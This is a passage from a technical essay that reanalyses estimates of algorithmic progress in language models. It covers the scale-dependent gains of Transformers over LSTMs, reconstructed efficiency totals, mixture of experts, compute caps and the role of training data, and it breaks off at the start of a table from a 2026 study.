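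At a loss of 4.4 nats instead of 5.3, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 29× instead of 7.9×. With the published coefficients, A/B is 39.7/86.2, or about 0.46, and the two formulas become:

gain₁(C) = 2.4 × 10^(−4) · C^0.280

gain₂(C) = 9.4 × 10^(−6) · C^0.388

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9 under the first convention and by 2.4 under the second. The two scaling laws cross at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP, and below that the LSTM would be more efficient.

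| Compute (FLOP) | Gain with the LSTM's compute fixed | Gain with the Transformer's compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7× | 15× |
| 10^17 | 14× | 37× |
| 10^19 | 49× | 220× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 365× | 3,600× |

The two gains in the last row differ by a factor of ten because they compare the designs at different losses. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would reach a loss of about 3.2, which a Transformer could match with 1/365 of the compute. A Transformer trained with the full budget would reach about 2.7, and an LSTM would need roughly 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. Both gains are correct, but a gain quoted for "2023 compute" is ambiguous unless the source specifies which design is trained with that compute.

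Gundlach and colleagues define their gain function by the first convention, but their results seem to follow the second. They attribute a gain of about 1,300× at 2023 compute to scale-dependent changes, which turn the LSTM into a well-scaled retro Transformer. The coefficients for that comparison give about 1,400× under the second convention and only 230× under the first.

Rounding also matters when extrapolating this far. An exponent published as 0.067 could be anything from 0.0665 to 0.0675. Varying both exponents within their rounding ranges, with the coefficients fixed, gives gains of 220× to 610× under the first convention and 1,600× to 8,200× under the second. At the two measured losses, the published exponents give gains of 6.8× and 25×, slightly less than the reported 7.9× and 29×. Exponents of 0.0931 and 0.0668, which round to the published ones, reproduce both reported gains. With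 these exponents, the gains at 2023 compute would rise to about 430× and 4,600×.

The team estimate a gain of about 77× at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. They don't give the budget, but they say the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Working back from 2023 at that rate gives a 2017 budget of about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP, and the two formulas give gains of 34× and 135× at that budget.

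Gundlach and colleagues consider 77× slightly higher than earlier estimates. They attribute an estimate of 60× to Ho and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of about 7× that Ho and colleagues give for the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20× to 50× from the LSTM-to-Transformer transition at around 10^19 FLOP, which fits the first convention but is far below the figure under the second.

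### How far the extrapolation goes

The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. The fit starts at 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM's exponent is estimated from roughly a tenfold range of compute. Over that range, the fitted gain rises from about 7× to 14× under the first convention. Even the 29× figure appears to be partly extrapolated, because the LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4.

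Applying the fit to 2023 compute budgets extrapolates the LSTM's scaling law by five orders of magnitude under the first convention and by almost nine under the second. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the scale-dependence might change with scale. For example, two lines that diverge at 10^17 FLOP could become parallel at 10^20, or diverge faster.

The reported statistical error is small, at most ±0.001 for each exponent, but it measures only how closely the points follow a line. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the loss floor and the data. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argues that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts results outside the range of the fit. Testing the LSTM's scaling law this way would mean training considerably larger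 LSTMs and comparing their losses with the prediction.

A small tuning error at the top of the compute range would have a large effect on the LSTM's exponent. If better settings lowered its reducible loss by 2% at 10^17 FLOP and changed nothing at 10^16, the exponent would rise to about 0.076, closing a third of the gap with the Transformer. An improvement of 6%, or about 0.17 nats, would close nearly all of it. Errors of this size are plausible, since removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss by 0.6 nats. But they would have to get worse with scale to explain the gap, because lowering the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size would leave the exponent unchanged.

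The team tested how much their reconstructed total saving for 2023, 3,360×, changes when the difference between the two exponents changes by 25%. That difference is 0.026, so a 25% change is only 0.0065.

| Point held fixed when the exponent changes | Total with a 25% smaller difference | Total with a 25% larger difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485× | 35,860× |
| Coefficient of the power law | 17× | 2.16 million× |

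The second row exaggerates the uncertainty. A power law's coefficient is its predicted reducible loss at 1 FLOP, so holding it fixed makes the line pivot at 1 FLOP and miss the measured losses. For example, lowering the LSTM's exponent to 0.0605 this way would imply a loss of about 6.2 nats at 10^16 FLOP, whereas the fit to the experiments gives about 5.3. The first row keeps the line close to the measured losses, but its highest total is still 74 times its lowest.

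A 25% error is also quite possible. Porian and colleagues (2024), whose results Gundlach's team use to check their own, found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 for Transformers alone. That spread is about half the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents. Some of it may come from choices that would shift both exponents together, which would make the effect on the gain smaller.

### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

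Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because their two-layer LSTM did worse at every size they tested and had a lower exponent. Melis and colleagues had also found one-layer LSTMs competitive at around 10 million parameters. One layer is therefore a reasonable choice for models of this size and doesn't obviously handicap the LSTM.

One layer is less clearly the best choice at much larger sizes. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found that LSTMs for speech worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width. The widest LSTM in the text experiment had 384 units, so this rule also suggests one or two layers there. A budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would suit a model with about ten billion parameters. At that size, the same rule gives 27 layers of about 7,000 units, while a one-layer LSTM would have to be about 32,000 units wide. The extrapolation therefore applies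 to a one-layer design that nobody would be likely to build.

Most of the parameters in the test LSTMs lie outside the recurrent layer, the part that processes the text. The largest LSTM is 384 units wide and has 20.5 million parameters. Its embedding table takes up 19.3 million of them, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest Transformer, by comparison, has about 16 million parameters in its layers. Much of the extra compute in the larger LSTMs therefore went into scoring the vocabulary, whereas in a ten-billion-parameter LSTM most of the compute would go into the recurrent layer. This difference could make the exponent at large scale higher or lower than the measured one.

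The learning rates for the largest LSTMs are another weak point. The team tested rates for widths up to 256 units, fitted a curve to the best ones, and used it to choose the rates for the final runs. The four widest LSTMs, from 288 to 384 units, were beyond the tested range. If the curve gave them poor rates, their losses would be too high, and these losses affect the slope most.

The LSTMs also learned from shorter stretches of text. Training a recurrent network involves tracing each error back through earlier steps, and developers usually limit how far back this goes to save memory. Here the limit was 32 tokens, in line with Melis and colleagues' recipe, while the Transformers could learn from connections across the whole 128-token passage. Larger models probably benefit more from distant context, so this limit could flatten the LSTM's scaling law. But LSTM developers used such limits at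 the time, and the experiment was meant to represent a strong pre-Transformer design.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings could even change the scaling relationship, and they note that the field took years to find the best way to scale Transformers.

### The dispute over exponents

Whether a change of architecture can alter a scaling exponent is an open question. The closest independent test is Droppo and Elibol's direct comparison of LSTMs and Transformers. They trained both on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next stretch of sound. The exponent for compute was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, with the same loss floor for both. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but the Transformer's steeper scaling implies that it would eventually overtake the LSTM.

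The gain also grows with compute for speech, but more slowly than in the text experiment. How fast it grows depends on the ratio of the exponents, which is 1.18 for speech and 1.39 for text. If the ratio for text were also 1.18 above 10^16 FLOP, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would be about 190× under the second convention instead of 3,600×. Speech and text may well scale differently, and the speech models used a different measure of loss, so this only indicates how much the result could vary.

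In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures with 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that they scale differently. The table shows the slopes of the lines they fitted to performance against compute. A higher slope means that performance improves more with scale. The slopes are comparable only with one another, because they are not exponents of reducible loss.

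| Architecture | Slope |
|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 0.54 |
| Transformer with gated activation | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolution | 0.32 |
| Performer | 0.25 |

The Performer replaces standard attention with an approximation that takes less compute. Going from 220 million to 740 million parameters lowered its loss only from 2.23 to 2.16, while the standard Transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. An automated search produced another variant, the Evolved Transformer. Testing only at the smallest size would have favored this design, which was slightly ahead of the standard Transformer there but behind it at the largest size, despite using more compute at that size.

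Designs close to the standard Transformer kept similar slopes, which fits the small difference between the modern and retro versions. However, Tay and colleagues didn't include an LSTM. They also trained every model for the same number of steps, so the larger models had less data for their size than the Chinchilla recommendation. This would make an architecture that needs more data as it grows appear to scale badly.

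The evidence that architecture has little effect on the scaling exponent comes mainly from studies of training data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the error but didn't change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022), a study of machine translation, as also reporting little change. Some theoretical work also predicts that the structure of the data, rather than the network, determines the exponent.

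These findings don't necessarily contradict the LSTM result, because an exponent for data is not an exponent for compute. In the Chinchilla equation, α describes the benefit of more parameters and β the benefit of more data. If developers divide their compute between the two in the best way, the exponent for compute is:

αβ / (α + β)

The published Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 for parameters and β = 0.28 for data, give a compute exponent of 0.154. Suppose an older architecture gains less from additional parameters, with an α of 0.20, but has the same β. Its compute exponent would be about 0.117, yet an experiment that varied only the data would find the same β for both designs. Hestness and colleagues could therefore be right about data while the Transformer still gains more from compute.

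Their study does support a different objection, that the LSTMs in the text experiment may have been too small for their long-run exponent to show. In that study, models trained on very little data did barely better than guessing, and the power law appeared only with larger training sets. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues similarly say that the exponent doesn't seem to depend on a network's size once the network is large enough.

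### A modern recurrent network at larger scale

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares the xLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM, with a Transformer at much larger budgets. It analyses 672 training runs of models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The runs used 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a range that includes the typical 2023 budget. Like the classic LSTM, the xLSTM summarizes earlier text in a memory of fixed size. But it alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, as a Transformer does, and can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

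In the experiments by Beck and colleagues, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer at every compute budget they compared. The exponents were almost the same, 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer at 22 tokens per parameter. They are lower than those in the smaller experiment partly because Beck and colleagues fitted them without subtracting a loss floor. The Transformer's exponent was higher by 0.001 to 0.003 at each of the five ratios of data to parameters for which they report both designs. If that difference is real, the xLSTM's advantage shrinks slowly as compute grows.

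Part of the xLSTM's advantage comes from long passages. Beck and colleagues trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the passage length. The xLSTM's recurrent layers need less compute, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. The smaller experiment used 128-token passages, where attention needs very little compute, so the classic LSTM had no comparable saving.

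These results make it unlikely that recurrence alone explains the classic LSTM's low exponent. The cause could be its particular design, its lack of depth or the training settings. The xLSTM dates from 2024, so developers in 2014 couldn't have used it. But if more layers and better settings alone would have made the classic LSTM scale as well as a Transformer, the growth in the measured gain would come largely from a weak baseline. Training well-tuned classic LSTMs with several layers at 10^19 FLOP or more would directly test this. At 10^19 FLOP, the published fits predict that a Transformer would need only about a fiftieth of the LSTM's compute to reach the same loss.

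## How much of the gap scale-dependent gains close

If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute as the small experiments suggest, it closes most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their typical budget for 2023, and got about 3,360×, roughly a factor of 6.5 below the headline estimate of 22,000×. However, the largest factor in that total is an extrapolation, and the historical data show little sign of such a large gain from Transformers.

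### The reconstructed total

The total is the product of three factors, which are rounded here.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings | Share of reconstructed doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Reconstructed total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |
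| Headline estimate | 22,000× | 14.4 | |
| Left over | 6.5× | 2.7 | |

The early Transformer is the retro Transformer from the scaling experiments, with a calculated adjustment to allocate its compute as developers did around 2020. The 2.6× is the product of 2× from mixture of experts and about 1.3× from switching from the retro to the modern Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains to the first two changes, which depend on scale. This figure is a share of the doublings in the reconstructed total, which would be only 2.6× without those changes. The same two changes make up 72% of the doublings in the headline estimate.

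The reconstruction leaves out data and tokenizers, so the comparable small-scale total is about 16×. Moving from tiny models to 2023 compute budgets therefore raises the total about 210-fold and shrinks the gap from nearly 1,400× to 6.5×. The team suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the rest.

The remainder grows to 28× if the headline rate applies to all eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Uncertainty in the LSTM's scaling exponent matters more, because it could move the total roughly tenfold in either direction.

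Giving the 2023 budget to the Transformer is the right comparison because the headline estimate describes how much more compute the old methods would need to match new models. If the LSTM gets that budget instead, the total falls to about 600× and the gap is 37×.

Multiplying the factors slightly understates the total because innovations can strengthen one another. If scale-invariant changes are worth 2.6×, a modern model trained with compute C matches an early Transformer trained with 2.6C. The early Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 1.4 times as large at 2.6C as at C (2.6^0.33 ≈ 1.4). Including this effect raises the total to about 4,600× and lowers the remainder to 4.8×.

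### The split between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended putting most additional compute into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla equation gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. To measure the gain from this correction, Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla equation to predict the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, then calculated how much compute a correctly proportioned model would need to reach that loss. The gain is 3.7× at the 2023 budget, but it doesn't grow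 steadily with compute. The two rules nearly coincide around 10^19 FLOP, and the gain rises to 1.2× at 10^20 and more than 9× at 2 × 10^23.

Ho and colleagues had estimated a smaller gain, from 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 to 4× for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. At PaLM's budget, the formula used by Gundlach's team gives about 26×. The estimates differ partly because developers never followed Kaplan's rule that far. Under that rule, a model with PaLM's budget would have had more than two trillion parameters and been trained on less than a tenth of a token per parameter, whereas PaLM was trained on 1.44 tokens per parameter. Applying the Chinchilla equation to PaLM's actual proportions gives 3.6×.

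This disagreement doesn't affect the reconstructed total. The scaling experiments compare the LSTM with a well-proportioned retro Transformer, and extrapolating that comparison to 2023 compute gives about 1,300×. Dividing by the 3.7× correction leaves 352× for the early Transformer. If the correction were only 2×, the early Transformer would account for 650×, and the product would still be about 1,300×.

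### The first version of the estimate

The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930×, leaving a gap of only 3.2×. It put the gain from switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer at 725×, about twice the current figure. The other two factors were the same.

The largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters in the first version and 20.5 million in the revised experiments. The Transformer's measured gain over the LSTM rose from 6.3× to 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, and from 26× to 29× at a loss of 4.4. The gain therefore grew by a factor of 3.7 between the two losses, instead of 4.1. That small change halved the extrapolated gain at 2023 compute.

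The revision also changed some ablation results, so the larger LSTMs may not be the only reason the total changed. But it changed in the direction one would expect if results from the smallest LSTMs understated how well LSTMs scale. Data from still larger LSTMs could move the total by a similar amount again.

### Growing budgets can look like progress

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets, more than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. When a method's advantage grows with scale, developers gain more from it each time they train a larger model.

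By their estimates, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77×, or 6.3 doublings, at typical 2017 budgets. By 2023, it had grown to 352× for a Transformer that still used the old split between parameters and data, which adds 2.2 doublings. Correcting the split added another 1.9, which were available only because budgets had grown so much. Rising budgets after 2017 therefore account for roughly 4 of the 11.7 reconstructed doublings. With budgets held at their 2017 level, the same innovations would still have been worth about 200×, which is most of the reconstructed doublings.

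The effect is clearest for a recipe that never improves. If a developer trains the same modern Transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute each time, and with the right split between parameters and data, the apparent progress depends on the reference algorithm.

| Reference algorithm | Apparent yearly progress of the unchanged recipe |
|---|---|
| LSTM | about 63% |
| Transformer with Kaplan's split, starting at 10^20 FLOP | about 26% |
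| Transformer with Kaplan's split, in the year before the 2023 budget | about 50% |
| The same Transformer | 0% |

Gundlach and colleagues report the 63% figure, but their published exponents give 48% with the LSTM's compute fixed and 73% with the Transformer's compute fixed. Adding mixture of experts to the recipe from the start would give it a constant 2× advantage over the ordinary Transformer but still no yearly growth.

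All these rates can be correct, because they measure different things. The first shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match the latest model, not how much less compute next year's model will need than this year's for the same performance. A rate measured against an old algorithm can therefore stay high after useful invention has stopped.

### What the historical regression would record

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method used to estimate it. He gives a hypothetical in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 with no change in algorithms, and argues that the method would count this as a tenfold algorithmic improvement. He doesn't test the claim on data or in a simulation.

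Ho and colleagues' regression uses each model's own size, training data and date, rather than comparing each new model with an LSTM. If every model in the dataset used the same Transformer recipe, size and data would explain the whole fall in loss, and the estimated rate of progress would be zero.

A dataset with both LSTMs and Transformers is more complicated, because the preferred equation gives all models the same scaling exponents. A simplified regression shows what could happen:

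ln(L − E) = c − k·ln C − q·t

Here c is a constant, k is the estimated benefit of compute, and q is the yearly improvement at fixed compute. Suppose every model from 2014 to 2017 is an LSTM, every model from 2018 to 2023 is the same modern Transformer, and their losses follow the curves Gundlach's team fitted. Suppose also that the typical compute budget grows 4.1-fold a year, reaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023, and that each year's models are spread symmetrically around it on a logarithmic scale.

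The regression then gives a k of about 0.083, between the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 and the Transformer's 0.093, and a q of about 0.052. Dividing q by k gives progress of 1.9× a year, or a halving time of 13 months. Over 9.6 years, this compounds to about 430×, less than the Transformer's extrapolated advantage of 3,600× over the LSTM at the 2023 budget.

The estimated progress in this example comes from the switch in 2018, whose effect the regression spreads over the whole period. Later growth in the Transformer's advantage doesn't add to the estimate, because the regression attributes that growth to compute by raising k. If the advantage had stayed at its 2018 value of 230×, the same regression would have given 2.2× a year. Scale dependence therefore makes measured progress slower here, which is the opposite of what Byrnes expects.

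The example is simplified, since developers didn't all switch to Transformers at once, and Ho's team fitted parameters and data separately, without a loss floor. But it shows that the 3,360× and the 22,000× are not quite the same kind of quantity. A history dominated by the switch to Transformers could produce a halving time of about 13 months, which is within the original 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, but it probably wouldn't produce a central estimate of eight months.

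### How large the Transformer's gain looks in the record

Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's gain directly from the 103 Transformers and 127 other models in their dataset. They added a factor to their equation that lowers every Transformer's loss by the same percentage, and estimated that percentage at 4.6% (95% interval: 3% to 7%). At 10^22 FLOP, this corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 6.6× (interval: 3.2× to 28×).

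The scaling experiments imply a much larger difference than the regression does. At 10^19 FLOP, the fitted curves give a loss of about 4.0 for the LSTM and 3.4 for the Transformer, a reduction of 16%. The regression couldn't measure how the Transformer's advantage changes with scale, but a difference that large should still have raised its average estimate.

The regression might underestimate the gain from Transformers. Transformers are more common in later years, so the date term may capture some of their advantage. The non-Transformer models also include newer designs, such as state space models, which process text through a fixed-size memory. Ho and colleagues note that differences in context length may also affect the Transformer's measured benefit.

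Evidence from translation is closer to the larger estimate. Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. This may be the source of the 60× that Gundlach's team attribute to Ho and colleagues. The 61-fold reduction fits their estimate of 77× for 2017 fairly well, although it includes every other improvement between the two systems and concerns a different task.

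Ho and colleagues also fitted the regression without any Transformers, which could show whether progress was fast before the switch to Transformers and independently of it. They got a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full dataset. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data are also compatible with no progress.

### The test for changing exponents

Ho and colleagues considered the possibility that algorithms had improved by changing the scaling exponents. In an appendix, they tested equations in which the exponents drift over time:

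α_t = α + r·log Y

Here Y is the year and r determines how fast the exponent for parameters changes. A similar equation applies to data. Estimates of r were generally between 0.001 and 0.01. An equation with changing exponents and no other progress had a prediction error of 0.063, about the same as an equation without any progress. Adding ordinary progress to the changing exponents reduced the error to 0.0486, which was no better than the preferred equation's error. Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had a negligible effect.

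This is weak evidence against scale dependence because the formula may have barely allowed the exponents to change. If Y is the calendar year, log Y rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so even an r of 0.01 would change the exponent by just 0.00005. Most versions of the regression also penalized large coefficients, which would discourage the very large r needed for a meaningful change. If Y instead counts years from the start of the data, an r of 0.01 could raise the exponent by a non-negligible amount, about 0.024 over the period.

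The poor fit points to the first interpretation. A higher exponent lowers the predicted loss of nearly every later model, so an equation whose exponents can change freely should reproduce at least some of the ordinary date effect, but this one reproduced almost none.

Even with a better formula, these data might show that Transformers are better than LSTMs but would be unlikely to show whether their advantage grows with scale. The preferred equation leaves out the loss floor, which makes the exponents smaller and closer together. When a floor of 1.9 is added back to the curves from Gundlach's team, total loss falls between 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP with average exponents of about 0.034 for the LSTM and 0.038 for the Transformer. If parameters and data contributed equally, each of their exponents would differ by about 0.009 between the two architectures. The standard errors in the main fit are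 larger than that, at 0.022 for parameters and 0.011 for data.

Another comparison in the same appendix is harder to reconcile with the reconstruction. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that gave Transformers their own exponents and had no date effect. Under this equation, Transformers and other models perform alike at the smallest scale and diverge as they grow, much like the curves in the scaling experiments. If the switch to Transformers explained most progress, this equation should have predicted losses nearly as well as one with a date effect. But its best error was 0.064, compared with 0.063 for the same equation with shared exponents and 0.0486 for the preferred equation with a date effect.

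The date therefore seems to capture a lot that the model's architecture does not. This could include many smaller improvements in methods, better tuning, better data and changes in evaluation. For example, Ho and colleagues report that switching from whole words to word fragments reduced perplexity by about 30% in one LSTM. At their fitted pace of 10% a year, that equals more than three years of progress. They expect the switch to appear as a one-time change, which could exaggerate improvement from around the release of GPT-1 onwards.

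The reconstruction shows that scale-dependent gains could be large enough to fill most of the gap, but not that they produced the trend in Ho and colleagues' data. Separate Transformer exponents did not replace the date effect, which suggests that scale-dependent gains produced only part of the trend.

### Mixture of experts may also depend on scale

The 2× gain from mixture of experts is the largest that the reconstruction treats as constant across scales. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as an estimate for a fixed number of experts and leave the effect of scale to future work. They cite Tay and colleagues as finding similar scaling for ordinary Transformers and mixtures of experts, though those results were noisy.

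Forethought argues that the gain is probably larger than 2× and grows with compute. It cites *Towards Greater Leverage* for a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, by Krajewski and colleagues, for 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both figures support Forethought's conclusion, but they disagree on the size of the gain. If it is already 20× at 10^20 FLOP and keeps growing, it should be well above 7× with a hundred times the compute. The designs or baselines must differ in some important way, and Forethought leaves open which growth rate is correct.

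The table replaces the 2× in the reconstructed total with other values. The 3× is Byrnes's guess, based on a reader's comment about the many refinements in DeepSeek-V3.

| Gain from mixture of experts | Reconstructed total | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 1,680× | 13× |
| 2× | 3,360× | 6.5× |
| 3× | 5,040× | 4.4× |
| 7× | 11,800× | 1.9× |
| 20× | 33,600× | None |

A design can affect the historical trend only if models in the dataset used it, so the last two rows may explain less of the gap than they appear to. Ho and colleagues based their equation on a scaling law for dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. They mention mixture of experts as a design that future models might use, citing rumors about GPT-4. If few of their models had this design, a large gain from it would be real progress but couldn't explain much of the 22,000×. The first row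 may then be the most relevant, which would leave a gap of 13×. The newer estimates are also for designs that developers refined after the period ended.

### Progress when compute stays fixed

The first version of the reconstruction also extrapolated to 2025 and put that year's frontier budget at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM from 2017 to 2025. The switch to early Transformers contributed 846× and the better split nearly 10×.

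Forethought estimates that the same innovations would be worth only 155× if training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Over eight years, a gain of 21,400× means that efficiency doubles about every 7 months, and a gain of 155× means that it doubles about every 13 months. The revised curves give a similar gain at 10^18 FLOP, about 180× including mixture of experts. However, the first version of the paper mentions progress of only 20× at 10^18 FLOP and doesn't explain how that fits with its other estimates.

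The doubling time is 13 months rather than 7 because the training runs are small, not because compute is held constant. If developers had been able to use 2 × 10^23 FLOP in both 2017 and 2025, replacing the LSTM with the latest methods would still have improved compute efficiency 21,400×, with a doubling time of 7 months. Forethought describes the difference as a rough halving of the speed of progress when compute stays fixed, but the 13-month figure applies to small models and does not predict what would happen if today's large training runs stopped growing.

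Both rates also depend heavily on the switch to the Transformer. Without it, the remaining innovations give a gain of about 2.6× over eight years at 10^18 FLOP, a doubling time of nearly six years. Forethought likewise notes that leaving out the Transformer makes the doubling time far longer.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from scale dependence about what would happen if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers would no longer gain more from existing methods by scaling them up. They might also fail to discover new methods, because one that does worse than others in small experiments could be much better in a training run that nobody has enough compute to do.

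Forethought finds this argument plausible but thinks scale dependence could also support the opposite forecast. If each level of compute makes a different set of methods useful, past progress is a poor guide to what remains undiscovered at the next level. If compute budgets grew to 10^32 FLOP and then stopped, researchers might still make rapid progress by finding many improvements that had been useless or undetectable at 10^27. This matters for whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without more computing hardware.

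The two forecasts differ mainly in how many useful methods they assume remain undiscovered at the final compute level. The LSTM comparison can't resolve this difference because it measures how much today's methods improve on those of 2017. Progress in a future with fixed compute depends on how much new methods will improve on today's at the same budget.

The same distinction affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10^24 FLOP and restrict algorithmic research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on growing compute, a cap would remain effective for longer and restrictions on research would be less necessary. But the Transformer's extrapolated advantage is already in the thousands at budgets below 10^24 FLOP. Under such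 a cap, developers could still get the full benefit of existing scale-dependent methods, as well as any new method that works at that scale. Slow progress at 10^18 FLOP is therefore weak evidence that a cap a million times higher would remain effective.

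## Better training data as an explanation

The regression by Ho and colleagues can't separate better data from better methods, so better data could explain some of the progress that the switch to Transformers doesn't. However, better data improves some measures of performance much more than others, and most of the evidence on data uses a different measure from the one used for the 22,000× estimate.

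### The argument that most progress comes from data

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge published *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He proposes dividing AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of compute and a remainder called "algorithmic progress". He thinks much of what forecasters attribute to algorithms comes from data. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls Millidge's argument the best he knows for this view.

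Developers can improve training data in several ways. Filtering removes spam, duplicates and other text that teaches a model little. Changing the mix raises the share of useful material, such as mathematics or computer code. Developers can also add synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training, often exercises similar to the tasks developers care about. Distillation also counts, because it trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs.

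Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the skills that people test. He also cites the Phi models as an example of large improvements at a fixed size and training budget. He lists few major algorithmic advances, mainly mid-training (an extra stage on selected data) and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and says that even these depend heavily on the data.

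He finds further support in what companies pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled and human-written examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year. This shows that AI companies value such data, but the spending is recent, so it is weak evidence about progress between 2014 and 2023.

Millidge acknowledges that he relies more on experience than on detailed evidence. Comparing finished models can't separate the quality of the data from its quantity or from post-training. As a better test, he suggests training architectures from 2022 and 2025 on data from both years, with the same compute.

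### Better data may not lower the loss that was measured

The 22,000× estimate is based on how well models predict text from Wikipedia and Penn Treebank. Better data can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss on those texts. Millidge himself expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, because Llama 2's training data was closer to ordinary web text. How training on exercises affects a model's ability to predict encyclopedia articles depends on how similar the two kinds of text are.

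Data can still have a large effect on loss. In the GPT-3 reimplementation described earlier, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text cut perplexity on WikiText by about a third. But training text didn't steadily become more like the test text over the period. Many early models, including the LSTMs that Melis and colleagues tuned, were trained on text from the same datasets as the test passages. Later developers used general web text, which resembles those passages less closely.

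*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a finding by Saada and colleagues (2025) that filtering with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, can improve benchmark results without lowering loss on high-quality text. Better data may therefore be a stronger explanation for the recent, benchmark-based rates of progress than for the older, loss-based rate.

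Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, partly because losses measured on different texts aren't comparable. They name better data as only one possible explanation for the progress their reconstruction doesn't account for. In an online discussion of the paper's first version, a co-author rejected the stronger reading that data must explain the remainder, and added that the team don't claim data explains improvements in capabilities more broadly, since their compute-equivalent gains are based on loss, not task performance.

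### Seven years of recipes and datasets

Patel and Han's study, published in September 2026, comes close to the test Millidge suggested. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained models using combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They differ in their optimizers, position encodings, normalization, activation functions and learning-rate schedules.

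The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from much larger web crawls. Its developers filtered it with a classifier trained to recognize text that improves a model's performance.

Patel and Han used five training budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters and training tokens to find the split with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection. All models used GPT-2's tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens. The final comparison used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. To calculate a gain, they divided the compute an older version needed for a given score by the compute a newer version needed.

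| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New model recipe | 1.24× (1.19× to 1.29×) | 3.7× |
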